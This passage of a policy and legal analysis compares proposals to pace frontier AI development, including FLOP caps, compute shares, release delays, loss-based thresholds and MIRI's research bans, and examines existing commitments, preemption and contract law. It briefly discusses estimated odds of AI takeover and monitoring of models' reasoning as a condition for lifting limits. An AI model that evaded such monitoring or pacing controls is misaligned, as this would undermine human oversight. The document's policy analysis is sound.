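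The 1 percent figure comes from a hypothetical example. The group supposed that a full-speed intelligence explosion would carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover and that its scheme could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The scheme would let a company advance as fast as it liked in ways that the assessors considered safe. Unlike a computing cap, it would also give a company credit for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the risk estimates would be judgments, and companies would press the assessors to keep them low. The group also warns that a hostile government could abuse such a system more easily than a computing limit that treats every company alike.

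### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Any capability threshold needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The *loss* measures how badly it does on text that it did not see in training. If the model gave the true next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

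L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss, so OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is the same number as the loss.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the dataset of its own computer code that OpenAI uses for this purpose, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent. A later model reached a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, and began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent.

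Part of his argument is that these steps look small. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator with a list of dangerous abilities can test only for those, while a limit on loss might stop a developer before an unforeseen ability appears.

Pachocki proposed a conditional limit, which developers would agree not to pass until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. He gave the example of a successor to the tools that currently read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simpler version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. This would be a timing rule if the number of months were fixed. Both versions use the same measurement, so measuring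 capability does not by itself determine which kind of rule a government has made.

Pachocki admitted several problems with his measure. Companies test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Its minimum is also unknown, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in loss will go with larger gains in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could allow a large gain in ability.

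Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 by publishing the same kind of curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious problem for a limit is that loss captures only the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

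A limit on loss alone could have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. Most of the progress came from later training and from models that reason step by step.

A company might also evade the limit on purpose. Larsen and colleagues note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals, and would combine it with other measures.

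A limit on loss has an advantage over a cap on training-run FLOP because it would catch progress from using computing more efficiently, which lowers loss without adding FLOP. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking in a personal capacity, argued that much of the recent acceleration comes from this kind of progress.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observed that OpenAI had not said where the first of its proposed limits should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI leaves these decisions to an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

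### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to restricting timing is that an American rule delays development only for companies under American control, while a Chinese developer could start the same training run today. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do alone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

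The most detailed reply is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow closely after American ones. Chinese companies do this by, among other things, training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already proved, so they have less to copy if the American companies slow down. ChinaTalk also argues that each step in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing falls behind by less than one might expect.

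The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate falls between ChinaTalk's two figures. The United States could therefore probably act alone safely if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, but would be taking a real risk otherwise. Both figures are estimates, and Chinese companies might change their methods once they had less to copy.

No figure would convince some people. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the objection to a slowdown is more psychological than technical. That may be true of many who raise it, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is safe.

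ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep building models but makes them wait longer before releasing new ones to the public. It does not count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the company would grow as fast as before. The T(x) test gives the same result if x is training a model, but if x is releasing one, this is an ordinary timing rule. The rule would probably preserve more of the American lead than a limit on computing, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

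Other critics distrust whoever would apply the limit. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of something similar in 2025.

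The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, according to UA.News, that companies usually capture a regulator over years and mostly in private, while the debate about AI is public and the public is wary of the industry. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic is plotting against its competitors, but a weaker answer to Le Pogam, because a rule can favor large companies even if nobody designed it to. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which spares small ones until they grow. Rules that set a fixed share of computing or a fixed number of days would also give officials less room for favoritism than rules that require them to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. People who distrust regulators therefore have some reason to prefer timing rules to conditional ones.

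Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi found no explanation for the last claim and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Scher and colleagues object that slowing down is not enough. They think that researchers are far from knowing how to control superintelligence and that only a halt is acceptable until researchers know how.

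Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a timing rule might be enough, because a government can set the delay in advance. If the work could take decades, as MIRI thinks possible, a government cannot choose a sensible date today and would need a conditional rule.

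### The proposals side by side

The last column takes x to be whatever the proposal restricts, such as a training run or the use of a model in research.

| Proposal | What it counts | Who checks | What ends the limit | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one training run | International agency, by monitoring chips | A decision that larger runs are safe, or an exception | Conditional, though Article IV alone reads as a ban |
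| MIRI agreement, runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one training run | International agency | Approval, or 30 days without a response or extension | Conditional |
| AI Futures Project, temporary pause | Share of computing that serves customers (100%) | Auditors | An end date, or a better measure | Timing with a date, otherwise conditional |
| AI Futures Project, 70% and 25% floors | Shares for customers and published safety research | Auditors inside the company | No fixed end; the government adjusts the shares | Timing |
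| Larsen and Dean, 15% cap | Share of computing for capability research | Independent auditor | A more durable policy | Timing |
| AI Futures Project, nine-month lag | Time since the model finished training | Auditors | Nine months | Timing |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Time since the model finished training | Government agency and embedded evaluators | The end of the period, unless the agency extends it | Timing, with a risk of repeated extensions |
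| Anthropic, 14 days | Time since the model finished training | Mainly Anthropic | 14 days | Timing |
| Amodei, capability thresholds | Measured capability | Government agency or licensed testers | Matching safety improvements | Conditional |
| OpenAI, limit on loss | Loss and other tests | Not specified | A milestone in monitoring | Conditional |
| OpenAI, limit relative to people | Capability compared with people's | Not specified | Greater confidence in safety and greater human capability | Conditional, and close to a content rule |
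| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated chance of catastrophe per month | Independent assessors | A low enough estimate | Conditional |
| Longer holds before release | Time before public release | Depends on the law | The end of the hold | Timing for release; no limit on training |

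## How would a cap on AI training runs fit the agreements already made?

Camarillo's quota ended up in court because the city had already promised Pardee that it could build. A cap on training runs would cause the same kind of dispute only if a government had promised an AI company that it could train. As of December 2026, most public commitments about AI are promises by companies to be careful, and governments have promised the companies very little in return.

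Suppose that the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP per training run and lasts for two years.

### What the companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board oversees both.

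None of the four layers sets a pace or a maximum size for training. The closest thing to a content rule is the companies' promise, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This resembles a weak product standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signers chose no common auditor or testing method, so each company largely decides how to show that it complies.

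Little in the agreement's wording would support a company's argument that the President accepted self-regulation by signing and so cannot now back a cap. The signers agreed that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops, and the President did not promise to avoid other laws in the meantime.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI. A legal cap would carry less antitrust risk, because companies that merely obey the same law have not conspired. Those that want to slow down therefore have a selfish reason to prefer a statute to another agreement.

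Trump had ordered a different voluntary arrangement in June, under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. This could delay releases if companies wait for the examination to finish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on an August meeting about the rules for frontier models. As the headline indicates, the government was not publishing them, so outsiders could not easily tell whether they included a waiting period.

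At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. This self-imposed, conditional rule covers development as well as release.

The pledge has turned out weaker than it sounds. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. About a dozen companies had published such policies by the end of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Governments have not tried to make the pledge binding at later summits, and the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures," according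 to MeriTalk.

OpenAI's promises of October 2025 have more force because the company made them to officials who can sue. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the change. It promised that its nonprofit parent would keep control and that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can also order the company to halt a model's release.

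That last power could delay or prevent a release, depending on what the committee demands, but it does not limit the size of training runs.

In this case the states did give something in return by letting the restructuring go ahead. OpenAI might complain that a state that allowed it to raise money for computing should not then limit the computing. Justice Kaus's reasoning in *Pardee* would probably defeat that complaint, because the parties settled who would control the company but not how large its models could be.

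### What governments have promised one another

In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. These agreements are about communication, so both countries could cap training runs, or refuse to, without breaking them.

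Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On his account, this is a content rule about one use of AI, with no end date. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A cap on training would be compatible with either version.

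A joint cap seems a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

Some other international statements are less compatible with a cap, because governments made them to encourage AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is mainly about supply chains, affirms a shared commitment to technological progress. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* expresses a desire for an approach to AI that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation."

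Paragraph 18 of the Camarillo judgment protected the spirit of the deal as well as its terms, and a two-year cap arguably goes against the spirit of these statements. But the statements express a desire to promote innovation without promising how fast it will happen, so a disappointed partner could protest but would struggle to identify a promise that the cap had broken.

### The statutes a cap would join

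California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. The law does not restrict how large a model a developer may train, or when, if it meets these requirements.

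New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring safety audits.

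The European Union's AI Act contains some content rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring, but its rules for the largest models are similar in type to California's. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would equal the threshold at which duties under the American laws begin. Even if no run exceeded the cap, new models could still become large enough for SB 53 to cover, because California counts all the computation that goes into a model, including later modifications, whereas the cap counts each run separately. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then modify it in two more runs of the same size, for a total of 2.7 × 10²⁶, well over the statutory threshold. A legislature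 that wanted to close this gap could copy California's way of counting.

A bill in Congress comes closer to regulating timing. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a threat of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

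Under Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days and could follow it with a final order of 90 days. The developer would wait at most 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding or let the developer proceed. Each renewal could last up to 90 days and would need fresh evidence that the danger was still imminent. The Secretary would also have to lift the order early if the danger passed.

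The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This probably wouldn't prevent a general cap. Congress could pass a later law, and a cap might be meant to give safety research time to catch up, which would not require a finding that a particular model is about to cause a disaster.

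In the table, "neither" means that a commitment regulates how carefully developers behave, or only how governments communicate.

| Commitment | Who is bound | Content or timing? | Effect of a two-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Slightly content: models must not hack | No conflict |
| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed, voluntarily | Both, through a condition about risk | A company might have to wait even if its own thresholds allowed a run |
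| OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI | Neither, unless the safety committee halts a release | No conflict |
| US-China agreement, September | Both governments, politically | Neither | No conflict; the dialogue could discuss a cap |
| US-China agreement, November | Both governments, politically | Content, on Bessent's account | No conflict |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Neither | Fewer new models might reach the threshold |
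| EU AI Act | Developers and users in the EU market | Content for banned uses, otherwise mostly neither | No conflict if the EU itself adopts the cap |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody yet, since it is only a bill | Timing if an order lapses, conditional if it can be renewed | An order could stop a run that the cap allowed |

### Could a state impose the cap?

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Congress has not broadly preempted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI statute at the time of a Washington conference on December 1, 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists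 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried other methods. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and cut off certain broadband funds to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that state laws like Colorado's AI Act are void to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the President nor the commission has authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

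EPIC seems right that an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but pressure can still lead states to weaken or drop AI legislation. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican bill in Utah that died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed." That bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, a much lighter restriction than a cap.

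Congress could settle the matter, but its members keep changing the proposal. In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI." The draft could have made a state that wanted a cap wait three years to impose one.

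The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A cap on training is none of these, so a state could argue that the bill does not bar it. The companies would answer that Congress had chosen short suspensions, based on evidence about a particular model, and that a two-year cap on everyone would undermine that choice. Courts sometimes strike down state laws as obstacles to a federal scheme even when Congress has not mentioned them. Based on the sponsors' July summary of the wording, the state has a somewhat better argument.

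That wording may change. On November 19 Trahan released an outline under which the federal rules would become a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. A cap looks like a more protective law, though a company could argue that it protects nobody if developers train in another state instead.

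For now, a state could probably enact a cap, but it should expect a lawsuit. One ground would be the commerce clause, especially if the cap applied to training outside the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers outside California.

SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Camarillo probably could not cap training runs as it once capped new houses. In Europe, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act authorizes it, according to its preamble, so France would have a hard time imposing a cap alone.

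### Who pays for idle chips

The problem extends beyond public promises to the very large commitments AI companies have made to suppliers. Developers often rent computing capacity for years ahead under "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that such contracts brought in nearly all its revenue.

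Suppose a developer has rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The bill is about $1.75 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over the two years of the cap. If 40 percent of the chips' time would have gone to runs that are now illegal, and the developer finds no other use for that time, it pays about $1.4 billion for chips it leaves idle.

The contract may say who bears that loss. Many contracts have a clause on changes in the law or events outside the parties' control, but these clauses often excuse a party only when it cannot perform. After a cap, the supplier can still provide the chips and the developer can still pay for them.

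If the contract has no term covering a cap, the developer could argue that the cap has destroyed the purpose of the deal. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). In August 1941 a dealer signed a five-year lease on a Beverly Hills lot to sell new cars. The following January the federal government stopped most sales of new cars because of the war. The landlord offered to lower the rent and let the dealer use the lot for something else, but the dealer left and stopped paying.

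The court held that he still owed rent. The government had restricted his business without making it entirely illegal, the lot was still valuable, and anyone in the car trade in the summer of 1941 could have seen that restrictions might come.

A developer would have an even weaker case on each point. It could use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models, and it could hardly claim surprise, since the heads of the largest AI companies spent the autumn of 2026 asking for limits on pace. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the developer would therefore probably bear the loss, and the supplier would lose money only if the developer could not pay. Developers who sign contracts now have good reason to ask for a clause that mentions caps.

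### A hypothetical data center

The following case is invented. In January 2027 a state signs a ten-year agreement allowing a company to build and operate a data center for training AI models. The agreement requires the company to comply with all applicable laws. The building opens in January 2029 with 100,000 chips. A year later the state legislature caps all training runs in the state at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, just before the company was due to start a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company sues, relying on its agreement.

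The four questions drawn from the Camarillo case give the following answers:

1. **Was the promise silent on time?** Yes. The state agreed to a data center for training and said nothing about when the company could start a run, or how large it could be.
2. **Did the state reserve the power to regulate?** Probably. The company will say that "all applicable laws" meant the laws of 2027, but Kaus read a very similar phrase in Pardee's judgment as including later ones.
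3. **Does the rule apply to everyone in the same position?** On paper it does. If this is the only data center in the state that could exceed the cap, a judge should look more closely at what the legislators were trying to do.
4. **Can the company still do what the state promised?** Yes, because the large run becomes lawful again in January 2032, when the agreement has five years left. Until then, the company can train smaller models and serve customers.

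The state would probably win. It might lose if the legislature had adopted the same cap in January 2036, because the cap would then outlast the agreement. The company could then never again use the data center for large runs under the protection it had bargained for.

The fourth answer is weaker for chips than for houses, because chips lose value faster than land. If the company expects its chips to be competitive for five years, a two-year cap takes up 40 percent of their useful life, but only 20 percent of the ten-year agreement. Justice Mosk's argument that rising costs could turn a delay into a refusal is therefore stronger here than it was in Camarillo, where Pardee's lots would still have been good building land in 1996.

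Even a timing clause might not protect the company from the cap. If its lawyers copied the clause from a housing agreement, it might give the company the right to "develop" the project at whatever rate it thinks best. In housing agreements, "develop" means build. The data center is already built and the cap does not slow construction, so the clause may not protect training. The company needs a clause that names training explicitly, perhaps a right to conduct training runs of any size at any time during the ten years, regardless of any later limit on their size or timing.

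That clause changes the first answer and affects the others, because the state has now promised the date as well as the activity. A court would normally let a term that specific prevail over a general duty to obey the law. The state gains little by arguing that everyone else must wait too, since the company bargained to be treated differently. The company also does not have to show that the delay ruined the project, because the cap itself breaches the agreement.

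The company might still have to wait. A state cannot bargain away its police power, so a judge may refuse to exempt one data center from a safety law and leave the company to seek damages instead. The clause would be of little use if only a county had signed the agreement or if Congress had imposed the cap. (A few states have also passed right-to-compute laws, which may protect a company that has no agreement at all.)

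### Where the housing analogy is weak

Pardee could go to court because it held a judgment that named it. A company that signs the Accord or the Seoul commitments receives no permission, so it has no right that could vest. The first of the four questions, whether a promise was silent on time, makes little sense when the company objecting to the delay also made the promise.

Voluntary pledges can become legally binding on the companies that make them. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company commits in its framework not to train beyond a certain level of risk, California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It would be unfortunate if the threat of fines led companies to promise less.

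Treaties need different treatment because Kaus relied on a default rule of California law, and no equivalent applies between countries. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), countries must read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose, and must also consider how the parties behave afterwards. The United States never ratified the convention but generally accepts these rules as customary law. These rules give more weight to a treaty's purpose than Kaus gave to paragraph 18, and in that respect are closer to Mosk's approach.

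A country whose treaties did not mention pace would still have a good defense for imposing a cap. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. The result would often be the same as in *Pardee*, though a few words in a treaty could change it. The EU lost the biotech dispute because it had broken a promise to avoid "undue delay," and neither Washington nor Beijing has described a similar promise in their agreements on AI.

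## Why is the line between timing and content harder to draw for software?

Camarillo's quota could regulate timing alone because homes are easy to count and stay the same while a builder waits. A house that Pardee had to build in 1988 instead of 1984 would still have had the same rooms on the same lot.

AI models have no such unit, so the law has to limit either the size of a training run or what the resulting model can do. The developer may care more about whichever one the law leaves unlimited.

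### A cap that weakens with age

Suppose a government permanently caps training runs at K FLOP, and a model with a given ability takes C FLOP to train today, which is more than K. For now nobody may train it. But researchers keep finding better methods and better data, so the same ability takes fewer FLOP each year. This is *algorithmic progress*, and g is the factor by which the requirement falls in a year. After t years the model takes C/gᵗ FLOP. It becomes lawful when that number has fallen to K, so the delay in years is

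t = ln(C/K) / ln(g)

If C is 10²⁶ and K is MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 100. That takes about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, 1.7 years if g is 16 and 1.1 years if g is 60.

The cap is therefore a content rule for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which it bans forever, and a timing rule for the ability that run would have produced, which it delays by perhaps one to four years. Also, no legislature chooses g, whereas Camarillo's voters chose their own rate.

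Nobody knows g very well either. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and other researchers examined models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists similar figures, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review whose author worked on some of the estimates, gives the threefold figure a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. Across that interval, the delay in the example ranges from 11 years to just over one.

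The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores on 38 tests. They then estimated how much capability extra computing adds by comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with the same methods. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Their estimate depends heavily on which family they use, and ranges from no progress to fiftyfold a year. By their central estimate, capability would rise at a little over half its recent speed even if nobody used more computing for training.

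The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest training run that could reach each of a series of test scores had shrunk. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was close to 60×. The rates for individual scores ran from about 2× to almost 30,000×. A commenter took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author replied that he had no confidence in any particular number and that his overall guess was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

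These studies partly measure different things. The MIRI analysis is about catching up, which is easier than going first because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one (*distillation*). The fast rates therefore seem right for abilities that existing models have. A slower rate is more plausible for abilities that no model has yet, because a worldwide cap would prevent anyone from first building the large model that distillation requires.

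A cap might also slow g directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. The main one was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the experiments found it 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, adds that most of the other innovations gave small gains that did not grow with scale and together came to less than tenfold. For runs of about 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates a resulting rate of only 2.23 a year, which would lengthen the delay in the example to 5.7 years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

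The Epoch AI review gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That implies a delay of two years, though it could easily be one year or six.

Progress is also uneven, which the formula leaves out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. C is known only for abilities that some model already has. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, but if it did, every delay in the example would be three times as long.

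### Why the drafters also restrict research

MIRI's agreement restricts research to try to keep better algorithms from weakening its limits on chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea," but argue that AI improves through both computing and algorithms, so it could keep improving through one if a government limited only the other. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, work that takes 16 chips today would take one chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. A sudden discovery could weaken the limits just as much with little warning. Researchers might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

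The agreement therefore covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain lawful. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

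Developers would also have to limit training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Like Belle Terre's list of permitted houses, this list would exclude anything new until officials added it.

These research bans are content rules because they specify what people may not investigate and set no end date. They could still end if the whole agreement did, or if officials changed what they cover. In the formula, a research ban that worked perfectly would make g equal to 1, and because ln(1) is zero, the delay would never end. Drafters can let a fixed cap lose its effect over time, so that it only delays development, or they can add a content rule to keep it effective.

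In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That looks about right for a cap close to the size of the largest current training runs. For a cap a hundred times lower, the formula suggests that the cap alone could restrain AI for a year or more, and possibly for several years.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* shows how much the compute cap and the research ban depend on each other. One of its reasons for counting FLOP is that they track capability reasonably well, especially when governments restrict algorithmic progress. The paper admits to gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that secret research won't make 10²² FLOP enough. It expects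 the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. Even if algorithms become only three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 times as much computing today.

The general case for caution doesn't help anyone choose between 10²⁴ and 10²³. The line at 10²² has a more practical basis, since hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

The proposed agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence. Its authors considered but rejected the broader aim of stopping all progress beyond today's models, which might appeal to people worried about their jobs. They still set the ceiling below the current frontier, so the agreement would forbid many improvements that they do not consider dangerous in themselves.

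### Abilities that arrive after training

A builder hands over a finished house, but a developer can keep adding abilities to a model after the main training run.

One way is post-training, which a simple cap on each run would count separately. In estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single post-training innovation usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the gain was equivalent to roughly ten times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. If developers found another tenfold gain after the cap began, the requirement in the example would have to fall by a factor of only 10 instead of 100, and at the threefold rate the delay would shrink from 4.2 years to 2.1. Epoch AI warns that there is too little public data to say how fast post-training improves each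 year.

Developers can also use more computing power for *inference*, which means running a finished model. Given a day, a model may solve a problem that it couldn't solve in a minute, without a new training run. In July 2025, Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that this use of inference had already made the EU's AI Act outdated, leaving its thresholds for training compute "onerous and confusing." He thought SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill with similar thresholds, would have had the same trouble.

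To cover inference, a government would have to limit how people use models that are already lawful. Such a limit would resemble Belle Terre's ban on boarding houses, which restricted what people did with a building, more than it would a housing quota. MIRI's agreement avoids this by leaving existing models in use. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it makes models dangerous. He adds that monitoring may be manageable if dangerous amounts of inference need so many chips that they can run only in large data centers, which inspectors would be watching anyway.

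### A tool for making the next model

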